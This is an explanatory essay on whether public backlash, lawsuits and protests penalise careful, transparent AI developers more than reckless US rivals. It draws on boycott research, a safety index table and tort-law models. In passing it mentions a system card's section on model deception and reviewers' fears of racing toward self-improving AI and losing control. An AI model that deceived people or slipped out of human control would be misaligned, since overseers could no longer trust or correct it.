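# Does public backlash restrain careful AI developers more than reckless ones within a democracy?

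## What does the claim say, and what must be true for it to hold?

Backlash against AI companies is organised or diffuse public opposition to them, including protests, boycotts, hostile press coverage, lawsuits and demands for regulation. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI also worry about the backlash, because they think it restrains careful developers more than reckless ones. On their account, public anger falls hardest on well-known companies that publish the most about their own failures. Companies that publish little, or that few people have heard of, carry on much as before. Enough pressure has a result nobody wanted, in which less careful companies build the most capable models of the time (the frontier).

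In this argument, a careful developer is a company that does more than its rivals to test its models for serious risks and to limit or delay them when tests go badly. The argument concerns companies within one democracy, which in practice means the United States. It does not cover the separate dispute over whether slowing American companies would help China.

Five American companies matter most. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google builds its Gemini models at its Google DeepMind laboratory. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and SpaceX's AI division, which Elon Musk founded as xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so the maker cannot withdraw them. Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI release such models, and Meta, Google and OpenAI have at times, so one company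 can be both a closed developer and an open-weight releaser. There are also startups, some with famous founders and hardly any public presence.

### Where the argument comes from

The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument in August 2022, before most of the backlash, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. Readers kept asking him why people who feared AI did not treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. He answered that a campaign of shaming would "disproportionately harm the companies most capable of feeling shame", which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. People with safety concerns had helped to found all three, and many of their employees took the critics seriously. He argued that if their leaders had second thoughts, or their staff grumbled and quit, the companies just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce, would take the lead.

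Alexander asked whether you would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044, dates he admitted he had made up. He conceded that if the gap were thirty years instead of four, safety research might advance so far that even a sceptical company would use it. So he accepted that pressure can delay superintelligence, but doubted that a short delay was worth having a worse company build it. He did not object to all pressure, and found it distasteful but acceptable for rules to let only three large companies do the research, slowly and carefully.

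Four months later, Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) reviewed the reasons people had given her for not trying to slow AI down. She credited this one to Alexander. In her summary, criticising people who advance AI mainly deters the friendliest and most cautious companies, so reckless ones win the race.

Grace's reply says little about the unevenness of the pressure and mainly challenges the assumption that it is worth racing to keep the careful side ahead. She treats domestic and foreign rivals together ("China or Facebook or someone less cautious") and models the contest as a game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. In that game, building is always the better move. Grace then adds a 50% chance that any building destroys everything, in which case both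 players lose ten. Against a rival who refrains, building now has an expected value of minus one and refraining has a value of zero. Against a rival who builds, building loses an expected six units and refraining loses ten. The best move is therefore to copy the other player. Her payoffs also imply that building is always the better move when the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never when it is above 90%. Grace says she made the numbers up, but they are enough to support her point that nobody should assume we are in an arms race without checking.

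She also replies that a victory for the more safety-minded team is futile if that team does not know how to make its system safe. In a second, more elaborate model, she finds that a careful player facing a rival who spends everything on speed should sometimes give up the race and spend everything on safety, because half of that work also makes the rival's system safer.

The plain-words version also applies to companies under public attack, and it is a serious challenge. The second model applies less well. It assumes that the slower side puts its effort into safety research, which the faster side then uses, but a company that is slow because it is paying lawyers and losing staff may be producing less safety research than before.

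Elsewhere in the essay, Grace argues that public dislike of genetic engineering slowed the whole field, even though few of the people who disliked it understood the details. If dislike of AI works the same way, it will hold back obscure companies as well as famous ones.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes individual restraint, in which one company slows down alone, from collective restraint, in which several slow down together through an agreement or because a government makes them. A company that drops out alone leaves in place whatever risks its rivals pose. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation because a national government can bind every company in its territory and no equivalent body exists between countries, though he is "still fairly pessimistic in a more absolute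 sense". This makes the domestic version of Alexander's worry easier to remedy than the foreign one. The answer therefore depends on whether the backlash leads to a boycott of one firm, which restrains that firm, or to a general law, which may restrain them all.

### The four steps

The claim is really four claims in a row:

1. Backlash lands more heavily on companies that are visible and that practise self-disclosure, which means publishing information about their own risks, test failures or incidents without being forced to.
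2. It costs those companies speed, money or capability.
3. It does not hold back their domestic rivals as much.
4. Those rivals are less careful, and close enough to the frontier for the difference to matter.

The claim fails if any of the four conditions is false. Activists and plaintiffs might choose their targets by size or conduct, in which case candour would not attract extra backlash. A company might be widely hated and still grow. Anger at one company might frighten investors, recruits and legislators away from the whole industry. The company that gains the lost customers might be just as careful as the one that lost them, or years behind it.

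The whole claim is less likely to be true than its individual steps suggest. If each of the four steps has a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the whole claim has about a 24% chance. It is also easy to mistake evidence for one step for evidence for all of them. For example, a large jury award against OpenAI would support the second step, but it wouldn't show whether a rival gained or how careful that rival was.

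The steps also differ in how hard they are to test. Testing the first means measuring the penalty for disclosure, which is the extra loss a company suffers because it revealed a problem, compared with an equally risky company that stayed silent. The silent company is hard to identify because its silence hides the risk. Testing the third step requires evidence of domestic leakage, the movement of activity from companies under pressure to companies in the same country under less pressure. Customers, researchers and investors can all move, though not necessarily to the same companies. Evidence of leakage would not by itself show that total risk rises.

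### Visibility, openness and caution

The argument is persuasive partly because it conflates visibility, openness and caution. A company is visible if many people use its products and journalists write about it. It is open if it discloses its own problems. It is careful if it tests for danger and holds back when it finds some. Backlash can fall on a visible company whether or not it is open or careful. The claim therefore holds only if the companies that attract pressure by being visible and open also tend to be the careful ones.

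Alexander's version relied on another property, the capacity for shame. His careful companies were vulnerable because their own staff half agreed with the critics. Disclosure can also make a company vulnerable, because a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer can use a damaging fact that the company publishes. A company can have one property without the other, since one that is little affected by criticism may still publish a great deal, while one with an anxious workforce may publish nothing.

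OpenAI is the obvious test of whether the properties go together, because it is clearly visible and fairly open, but people disagree about how cautious it is. It publishes a system card with its major models, which reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and known problems. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, includes a section on deception. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the company decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds, which is by definition what a careful developer does. Two months earlier, though, the expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had criticised OpenAI because its leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group and its public positions on policy do not match its stated commitments on safety. Several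 reviewers also described both OpenAI and Anthropic as racing towards AI that improves itself, at the risk of an irreversible loss of control.

The index contains a small example of the penalty for disclosure. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external safety testing related to its own internal use of a model, and it said that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The Future of Life Institute then advised OpenAI, and no other company, to assess such risks before broad internal use. The other companies may have done better or worse, but they did not report what they did. OpenAI still ranked first in the index's risk assessment section, so its disclosure did not badly hurt its score.

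Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns OpenAI, and readers who disagree about how careful the company is will draw opposite conclusions from it. Those who consider OpenAI careful will see a backlash against it as the kind of case Alexander feared, while those who consider it reckless will see the same backlash as achieving what supporters of the backlash want.

### Grading the companies

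The index is the most detailed public attempt to compare companies' caution. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains, each in the domains they knew. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then gave the six domains equal weight in an overall score on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The five American companies scored as follows.

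| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
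| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. All five companies have one, though the reviewers complained that all but xAI had weakened their pledges to pause.

Taken at face value, the table supports the part of the fourth step that concerns caution. Grades differ noticeably among American companies, and business that moved from Anthropic to xAI would go from the top of the list to the bottom. A move from Anthropic to Google would matter much less. Alexander's 2022 guesses were only partly right. Meta trails the three companies he thought careful, but Salesforce is not in the index, and xAI, the American company with the worst grade, did not exist when he wrote.

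The existential safety row gives the claim less support. It covers preparation for extreme risks, including loss of control over future systems, which is what Alexander and Grace were arguing about. American companies' grades in this row range from D+ to F, and the reviewers judged even the leaders' efforts inadequate. This fits Grace's reply that if the careful companies could not control a superintelligence either, it matters less which company builds one. The gap between companies is wider for more ordinary harms, so more could be lost through leakage.

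Using these grades to test the claim is a problem, however, because they partly measure openness. Information sharing is one of the six domains, and the reviewers relied mainly on public documents for the others. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A secretive company with excellent safeguards would get a bad grade. If we used the grades to measure caution, any penalty on open companies would look like a penalty on careful ones, and the claim would appear true partly because of how we had measured caution.

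A rough way to gauge the size of this problem is to drop information sharing and average the published letter grades for the other five domains. Anthropic then scores about 2.4, OpenAI 2.0, Google 1.8, Meta 1.0 and xAI 0.3, so the order does not change. The current harms domain is a better check because it relies heavily on safety benchmarks from outside groups such as Stanford University and the Center for AI Safety, and it gives much the same order. But that domain also counts publicly reported incidents, and a chatbot with a vast number of users will generate more reports than an obscure one, so visibility lowers the grade here.

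The Future of Life Institute's grades also have more familiar weaknesses. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its fears. Mistral, a French maker of open-weight models, came last of the nine companies and received a D- for information sharing. It told Axios that the approach penalises open releases, where each customer can add the controls it needs. Mistral has an interest in saying so, but its complaint exposes an ambiguity in what "open" means, since a company can give away its model's parameters while disclosing almost nothing about the model's dangers.

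The institute also concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture, which leaves few documents behind. One crude measure of that culture is how many employees signed an open letter of July 2026 in which staff at AI companies asked for the means to pace frontier development. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that Andrew Trask divided the signatures from each company by its headcount on LinkedIn. He found that 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, while SpaceX was conspicuously missing. This ranking matches the index without relying on company publications, though it may partly reflect where the organisers had friends.

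The index's largest gap is that it grades no American startups and no American companies whose main AI business is releasing open weights, two of the groups to which activity is supposed to leak. The institute chose companies that had deployed top models or were still investing in new ones, with some allowance for regional balance.

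## Which companies do activists and boycotts choose?

Most research on how activists choose their targets covers older industries, such as food, clothing and mining. AI companies have faced too few protests for useful statistics, so this research is still the best evidence on the first step of the claim, that backlash falls more heavily on companies that are visible and open about their risks.

### Does a good name protect a company?

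King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, tested two opposite predictions about boycotts. The first is that a good reputation protects a company, because activists feel goodwill towards companies that seem to behave well (the reputational halo effect). The second is that a good reputation makes a company a more attractive target (the reputational liability effect).

In a study of boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005, companies with better reputations beforehand were more likely to be boycotted, and so were companies that had announced more socially responsible acts in the preceding six months. Announcing these acts did not keep activists away and may have attracted them.

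King and McDonnell offer two explanations. One is that a company with a reputation for responsibility creates expectations, so people notice more when it falls short of them, and its image suffers more. The other is that activists often want to reach the public as much as they want to change one company, and a famous target brings their cause more attention, largely regardless of how the company behaves.

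King's other work supports the idea that publicity matters. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, he says that the typical boycott has little effect on sales, and that media attention does more than petition signatures to make a boycott effective. In a study of 133 boycotts from the same years, summarised by Kellogg, the business school where he teaches, he found a clear link between a company's reputation and press coverage. About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession. An organiser with little money would have good reason to pick a well-known company.

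If activists mainly want publicity, a company can do little to avoid them except be less famous, and its openness hardly matters. If they are instead reacting to broken expectations, a company that promises to be careful takes on a risk that one without promises avoids. But neither explanation implies that admitting a fault attracts protest. King and McDonnell counted announcements of good deeds, which are closer to advertising than to admitting a fault. Their result is therefore more relevant to Anthropic's reputation as the safety-minded laboratory than to the effects of OpenAI publishing a system card with a section on deception.

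The way researchers collect boycotts may also exaggerate the effect of fame. King's 133 boycotts came from coverage in five national newspapers. Newspapers may never report a boycott of a little-known company, so studies that rely on the press will tend to miss it. Timing is another problem, because a company that hears activists complaining may start announcing good deeds before anyone declares a boycott. In that case, the threat led to the announcements, not the reverse.

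Sharon Gilad reviewed an early version of the study in 2013 for Jotwell, an online journal in which scholars discuss work they like. She concluded from its findings that responsible companies attract pressure and become more responsible, while irresponsible ones attract less attention and have little reason to improve. Alexander drew a similar conclusion about AI nine years later. Gilad was not surprised that activists choose companies with strong reputations, since such reputations mostly reflect commercial success. The result about announcements troubled her more, but she suggested that announcements may be a poor guide to how a company behaves, and that activists may be seeing through them.

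Anyone who uses this research to defend AI companies has to consider that the companies with the most to hide may also make the most announcements. If so, activists who go after them are choosing their targets well. An AI company that talks constantly about safety isn't necessarily careful. King and McDonnell explain the targeting by broken expectations, which already assumes that the company did something at odds with its image.

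### Do activists go after the worst companies?

Some researchers have found that bad conduct attracts activists. Breitinger and Bonardi (2016), in *Private Politics Daily*, describe a study by Rehbein, Waddock and Graves of 1,944 shareholder resolutions, which are proposals that investors vote on at a company's annual meeting. The resolutions concerned labour and the environment, and activists submitted them to 600 American companies in the 1990s. Companies with worse social records received significantly more.

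Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, built a simple model of an activist campaign and tested it on American environmental campaigns from 1988 to 2003. According to Breitinger and Bonardi, the data covered 552 campaigns against 273 companies. Companies in polluting industries were more likely to be targeted, as we would expect if activists were choosing companies that cause harm. But smaller and less visible companies were less likely to be targeted, so a polluting company could still avoid a campaign because it was little known.

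Lenox and Eesley also argued that activists would prefer companies short of cash, because a rich company can pay lawyers and publicists to fight back. For AI, this would mean more pressure on startups than on Google. Other researchers argue that wealth attracts attention, which would mean more pressure on Google than on startups.

Breitinger and Bonardi's own study examined everyday criticism online and in the press, which takes less effort than a campaign. They reasoned that critics acting as watchdogs would target problems wherever they occurred, while critics seeking attention would concentrate on well-known companies. Among 451 multinational companies between 2006 and 2009, critics concentrated on large, visible ones, especially those that sold consumer goods or belonged to controversial industries such as tobacco and mining. They also focused on companies based in countries with high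 living standards and good education, where they could expect a sympathetic audience. Breitinger and Bonardi warn that this pattern leaves many other companies under little scrutiny.

| Study | Type of pressure | Companies that attracted more of it |
|---|---|---|
| King and McDonnell | Boycotts | Those with better reputations and more announcements of good deeds |
| Rehbein, Waddock and Graves | Shareholder resolutions | Those with worse social records |
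| Lenox and Eesley | Environmental campaigns | Larger, more visible ones, and those in polluting industries |
| Breitinger and Bonardi | Online and press criticism | Large, visible ones that sold to consumers or belonged to controversial industries |

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A company can have an excellent reputation, regularly announce good deeds and still treat its workers badly. It would rank among the good companies on King and McDonnell's measures and among the bad ones on a measure of its labour record.

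The type of pressure may also matter. A boycott needs customers and reporters, but during the years these studies cover, an activist could submit a shareholder resolution after holding $2,000 of a company's stock for a year. *Through the mud or in the boardroom* starts from the premise that activist organisations differ, and religious groups and activist investors may choose different targets from street protesters. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since earlier research found that the same types of companies attract both boycotts and resolutions.

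Activists may also choose in two stages, first an industry that does harm and then its best-known company. *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks* (Amer and Bonardi, 2023) gives the example of Nike. Campaigners against sweatshops chose it in the 1990s because it led its industry, although many of its competitors also relied on sweatshops. A study that compared industries would find that these campaigners chose their target because of harm, while one that compared only clothing companies would find that they chose it because of fame.

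The formal model in *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* also predicts that an activist choosing between companies in different industries tends to pick the one with the weaker reputation or the one more sensitive to its reputation. This sensitivity is close to what Alexander called the capacity to feel shame. The same model explains why activists sometimes press a consumer brand instead of the suppliers who cause the harm.

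Studies consistently find that size and visibility attract activists, but their findings on good conduct conflict. The first step of the claim is that openness adds to the pressure, so evidence about visibility alone isn't enough to establish it.

### What happens to companies that respond?

McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, counted the boycotts and shareholder resolutions on social issues that 300 large American companies faced from 1993 to 2009. Companies that faced more of them in one year were more likely, in the next, to start publishing a social responsibility report or to set up a board committee on the subject. The researchers regard both steps as defensive.

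They then tested whether these steps made companies easier to persuade, using the companies' responses to shareholder resolutions. A company could agree to a proposal, in which case its sponsors withdrew it. It could let the shareholders vote, which the researchers treated as neutral, or it could ask the Securities and Exchange Commission for permission to leave the proposal out. If a company received V proposals, agreed to P and tried to exclude N, its score for receptivity was:

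- (P² − PN)/V² if P was larger than N
- (PN − N²)/V² if N was larger than P
- 0 if they were equal

The score runs from 1, for a company that agreed to every proposal, to −1, for one that fought every proposal. A company that agreed to three of four proposals and fought the other would score (9 − 3)/16, or about 0.38.

McDonnell and her colleagues matched 121 cases in which a company adopted a report or committee with 121 similar companies that had not. The adopters became more receptive relative to their matches, and the difference was still there up to four years later. Part of the difference arose because the matched companies became less receptive.

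The companies became more receptive by adding reports and committees, but when the researchers repeated the test with an outside agency's ratings of social responsibility, they found no significant improvement. This gives Gilad's objection some support. The evidence is imperfect because more than a quarter of the ratings were missing and the researchers had to estimate them statistically.

In the same study, McDonnell and her colleagues argue that a social responsibility report gives outsiders information that makes it easier to point out where the company falls short. An AI company's system card could do the same. But the researchers measured how companies treated activists after publishing, and did not separately measure whether publication led to more attacks. A company might see the extra leverage this information gives outsiders as a penalty, though the researchers regard it as a gain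 for accountability.

In their data, resistant companies faced the most boycotts and resolutions, and neutral companies the fewest. *Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017), by the same researchers, argues that activists prefer the most receptive companies, which offer easy wins, and the most resistant, which make good villains. If this is right, cooperating with activists brings a company more requests, and a company that wants to avoid their attention should neither help nor fight them.

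That would be bad news for an AI company that invites scrutiny. However, the neutral companies were also the smallest and received the least media attention, so we can't tell from the simple comparison whether neutrality or obscurity protected them. The comparison also gives no sign that activists were punishing companies for being responsible, because outside ratings of social responsibility did not differ significantly between resistant, neutral and receptive companies.

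Amer and Bonardi argue that when activists attack one company over the environment, others in its industry expect to be next and may improve before anyone attacks them. Improving reduces the damage from a later attack, but it also makes a company more visible and so a better target. They predicted that only companies in the middle of their industry's environmental ranking would respond by investing in better practices, and their data on the 350 largest British companies supported this.

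If AI companies behave similarly, a protest against one of them could make some of its rivals more careful, contrary to the third step of the claim. But it would probably not influence the worst companies, which are the ones the argument is about. The AI industry also has only a few leading companies, so a pattern found in 350 British companies may not apply to it.

### Which AI companies have protesters chosen?

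The same few people organised several of the AI protests of 2025 and 2026, so these protests are not independent observations. But the organisers usually explained why they chose a particular company, and boycott statistics don't include that information.

StopAI, a small group that wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks), concentrated on OpenAI. Its members repeatedly blocked the entrance to the company's San Francisco offices, and police arrested several of them in February 2025. They objected to what OpenAI was trying to build, so more thorough testing of its models would not have ended their protests.

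PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, chose Google DeepMind because Google had broken a promise. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies had made public commitments on safety testing and transparency. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and the report it published weeks later contained little about outside testing. At the end of June PauseAI held a mock trial outside DeepMind's London office. Its organisers said that if Google got away with breaking its word, other companies would conclude that safety promises didn't matter.

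This is close to King and McDonnell's explanation based on broken expectations, since PauseAI could accuse Google of breaking a promise only because Google had made one. But the promise can't fully explain the protest at DeepMind. xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, and in May 2025 it missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework. Watchdogs noticed, but no comparable protest followed. A less careful company broke a similar promise and attracted less anger, as the claim predicts. However, this is only one comparison, and Google is much larger and better known than xAI.

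In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who had taken part in StopAI's blockades, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. The Verge reported that he cited a 2023 interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. He also rejected as self-serving the argument that responsible people should build powerful AI because it is inevitable. Of all these protests, this one looks most like a penalty for candour, because Amodei had stated a risk openly and Reichstadter used the statement against him. But Reichstadter objected more fundamentally to Anthropic building the technology at all, and he would presumably have objected just as much if Amodei had not shared his estimate.

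A few days later, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. Such a request makes most sense if the recipient might agree, which fits the argument in *Taking Aim* that receptive companies attract activists. Trazzi was also asking for what Carlsmith calls collective restraint.

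The marches of early 2026 put pressure on more companies. In February, PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched through King's Cross in London, where OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have offices. In March, Trazzi organised a march in San Francisco that stopped at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and made much the same request for a conditional pause. The route included both Anthropic, which gets the best grade of the American companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, and xAI, which gets one of the worst. The three companies were within walking distance of each other, which may partly explain the route.

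Campaigners with other concerns have targeted xAI more directly. In 2025 residents of Memphis, Tennessee, and civil rights groups campaigned against the gas turbines powering its data centre there, over fears of air pollution. In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, a coalition of advocacy groups urged Apple and Google to remove Grok and the social network X from their app stores. The coalition was pressing companies that care more about their reputations to act against one that cares less, much as the formal model would predict. The consumer boycott that moved users from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026 was also about issues other than safety disclosures, mainly OpenAI's political ties and military work.

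A company's caution does not explain these choices well, since protesters went to both Anthropic and xAI. Size and a place at the frontier explain them better, and location probably helps to explain which large companies had protests outside their buildings. PauseAI based its case against Google on broken promises, but StopAI did not need a broken promise to blockade OpenAI, nor did Memphis residents need one to oppose xAI.

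None of these protests singled out a little-known startup. Protesters did gather outside Meta's San Francisco office in 2023 because it was releasing open-weight models, which it could never take back, but Meta was already one of the best-known companies in the world. A startup that released the same kind of model, with or without a safety policy, would be a much less useful target for an organiser seeking press coverage.

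## Do courts and juries penalise companies that study their own risks?

Activists who want publicity can target a famous company without knowing anything about its safety tests. A plaintiff's lawyer, however, has to prove a case, and a document in which the company describes the danger in its own words helps a great deal. If openness harms companies regardless of their fame, the harm should be visible in court cases.

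American courts can award compensatory damages to people injured by a product to make up for their loss. They can also award punitive damages to punish outrageous conduct, such as consciously disregarding a serious risk. Unlike a company that never looked for a danger, one with a test report describing it cannot say that it did not know.

### Viscusi's experiment

The economist W. Kip Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, argued that juries punish companies for weighing risks against costs, even when the companies do it properly. He began with two verdicts against car makers. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people severely burned in a Chevrolet Malibu fire, partly because the company had analysed the risk of such fires and the cost of design changes. Another jury imposed $250 million on Chrysler after a six-year-old boy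 died when the rear door of a minivan opened in a crash. The plaintiffs said that Chrysler had analysed the faulty latch and chosen not to repair it. A judge later cut the General Motors award to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court overturned the Chrysler award.

Viscusi tested whether people would punish a sound analysis too. He gave 489 people who were eligible for jury service a written case about a car accident, with a different version for each group. In the main versions, a car maker had decided against a change to its cars' electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths and cost $400 a car, or $40 million in all. All participants read that the courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since corrected the design. After reading standard jury instructions, they said whether they would add punitive damages,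 and how much.

In one version, the company did no analysis. It had thought the risk insignificant, and it pointed out that the car had one of the best safety records in its class. In another, it compared costs and benefits, valuing each life at $800,000. Like the figures real car makers had used, this was based on court awards. In a third, it valued each life at $3 million, the figure the federal road safety agency then used in its own decisions. At that value, the ten lives were worth $30 million, less than the $40 million cost of saving them.

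Viscusi (2015) reports the results in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, along with those of a follow-up in which 206 people each read one of two further versions.

| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
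| Follow-up: an engineer's analysis, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Follow-up: analysis, plus an account of how such studies had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

The company that put the highest value on life received the heaviest punishment, ten times as much as the company that did no analysis. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand. Jurors who wanted to make the company care more about safety may have felt they had to go well above its own figure. The median awards fit this explanation, at 4.4 times the company's value of a life in one version and 3.3 times in the other.

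The experiment is better evidence about the size of punitive awards than about how often people make them. In the working-paper abstract of his article, Viscusi says that analysis made people more likely to award punitive damages, but in the published abstract he says only that sound analysis did not make such awards less likely. Without any analysis, 85% of people already favoured punitive damages, so the share had little room to rise.

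### What the critics dispute

The psychologist Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted the result and found it unsurprising. People had been furious to learn that Ford, on the basis of a similar calculation, rejected an $11 safety change to its Pinto car that it expected could prevent almost 200 deaths from burns. But MacCoun disagreed with Viscusi that the cause was hindsight bias, which makes an accident seem more predictable once it has happened. Psychologists test for this bias by comparing people who know the outcome with people who don't, but everyone in Viscusi's experiment knew that the accident had happened. The versions differed in the company's reason for not spending the money.

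The respondents may therefore have been judging the company's reason for not removing the danger. Many people think it is worse to foresee deaths and decide that preventing them costs too much than to underestimate a danger. If the respondents agreed, they were punishing the company for knowingly leaving a danger in place. Viscusi did not test a case in which a company studied a risk and then removed it, and such a company would usually have no accident to defend. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to his scenario is releasing a model after its own tests have found a serious fault.

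Neil Vidmar's *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (2004) criticised the wider research programme Viscusi belonged to, which produced a 2002 book on how juries set punitive damages. Vidmar objected that the mock cases were very short, left out the defence's arguments and counter-proposals, and overwhelmingly favoured the plaintiff. He also noted that real punitive awards are rare. Florida's state courts averaged about 23 a year between 1989 and 1998, and just over 7% of those, fewer than two a year, concerned dangerous products. This suggests that few companies ever face a jury in such a case, but it doesn't show how often jurors punish those that do.

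The oil company Exxon paid for most of the programme, though it may not have paid for the car experiment in particular. It cited the research in court while appealing against an award of about $5 billion over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Vidmar drew attention to the funding but judged the experiments on their merits. He reports that Neal Feigenson, who reviewed the 2002 book at length in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, thought many of the book's findings agreed with other research but were presented in a slanted way.

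These objections cast more doubt on the dollar figures than on the ranking. Every version of Viscusi's case was short and favoured the plaintiff, so that alone can't explain why one group awarded ten times as much as another. But his respondents decided without deliberating or hearing a defence lawyer. When the follow-up added a few sentences that a defence lawyer might say, the median fell back to $1 million. So the penalty might be much smaller in a real trial if the company had a good explanation.

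General Motors had lawyers and still lost, but its analysis was poor. According to Viscusi, the company's memo valued a life at about $200,000, which made a safer fuel tank worth only about $2.20 per new car, while the plaintiffs put its cost at $8.59. At the $7 million per life that economists were using by the time of the trial, the tank would have been worth about $77 per car. The jurors may have been reacting to an indefensible decision, which the memo only made easy to prove.

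Viscusi also thinks that car makers learned the wrong lesson from these verdicts and stopped studying safety. General Motors' 315-page report on its investigation of faulty ignition switches, which had caused 13 documented deaths by 2014, mentioned no safety study of the switch. The company had also told staff to avoid the word "defect". The link to the earlier verdicts is Viscusi's inference, and companies have other reasons to avoid bad news. Ignorance did little to protect General Motors, which paid the maximum fine for failing to report the defect and recalled 29 million vehicles for this and other faults.

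### Why a company might prefer not to know

Suppose an untested product has a 10% chance of causing harm, for which the company would pay damages of 100. Its expected cost is 10. A free test would let the company halve the chance to 5%, but if harm still occurred, a court would make it pay 300 because it had known about the risk. Testing would make the public safer but raise the company's expected cost to 15.

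The assumed tripling falls within the range found in Viscusi's first experiment. If we add the $800,000 in compensation to the median awards, the company paid 2.4 times as much after an analysis that used the lower value of life as it did with no analysis, and 6 times as much after one that used the higher value. In the follow-up, however, the company that explained the benefits of its studies paid no more than the company with no analysis.

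The result depends on the legal rule, as these variations show.

| Legal rule | Expected cost if untested | Expected cost if tested |
|---|---|---|
| Triple damages for known risks only | 10% × 100 = 10 | 5% × 300 = 15 |
| The same damages whether or not the company knew | 10% × 100 = 10 | 5% × 100 = 5 |
| Triple damages for known risks and for risks the company should have tested for | 10% × 300 = 30 | 5% × 300 = 15 |
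| Triple damages for known risks, but a company that tested wins half its cases | 10% × 100 = 10 | 5% × 50% × 300 = 7.5 |

Only the first rule discourages testing. Even under that rule, a test would be worth doing if it found a way to cut the chance of harm to 3%, since the expected cost would be 9. The company is better off not testing only when testing raises the damages by a larger factor than it lowers the risk.

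Steven Shavell analysed the general case in 1992. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so it gains from every test that prevents more harm than the test costs, as in the second row. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so its incentive to test depends on what courts count as care. It has good reason to test if courts ask whether it should have found out about the danger, but it may prefer to know less if they ask only whether it acted sensibly on what it knew.

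A duty to publish test results can also discourage testing. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a seller who must disclose every result may choose not to test. Without such a duty, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and is hiding the result, which gives the seller a reason to test and publish. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell found in 2012 that companies may learn more about the dangers of their products when the law lets them withhold bad results, although consumers then hear less of what the companies know. A law that requires disclosure but not testing could therefore leave both companies and consumers knowing less.

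### Does this apply to AI developers?

Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) that tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, gives AI developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks. A company that investigates or discloses them can point to its diligence, but it also gives plaintiffs evidence that the product caused the harm and that the company knew it might. He thinks much of this disincentive comes from ordinary market pressure, because bad news about a product also damages the company's reputation, and that lawsuits add to it.

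The same is true of chemicals and cars, but regulators can order the makers of those products to test them and report dangers. Ramakrishnan says AI has no comparable regime, though he notes that California and New York now require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols. He also thinks ignorance is more dangerous in AI, because nobody yet understands the worst risks well and most of the people and equipment needed to study them are inside the companies.

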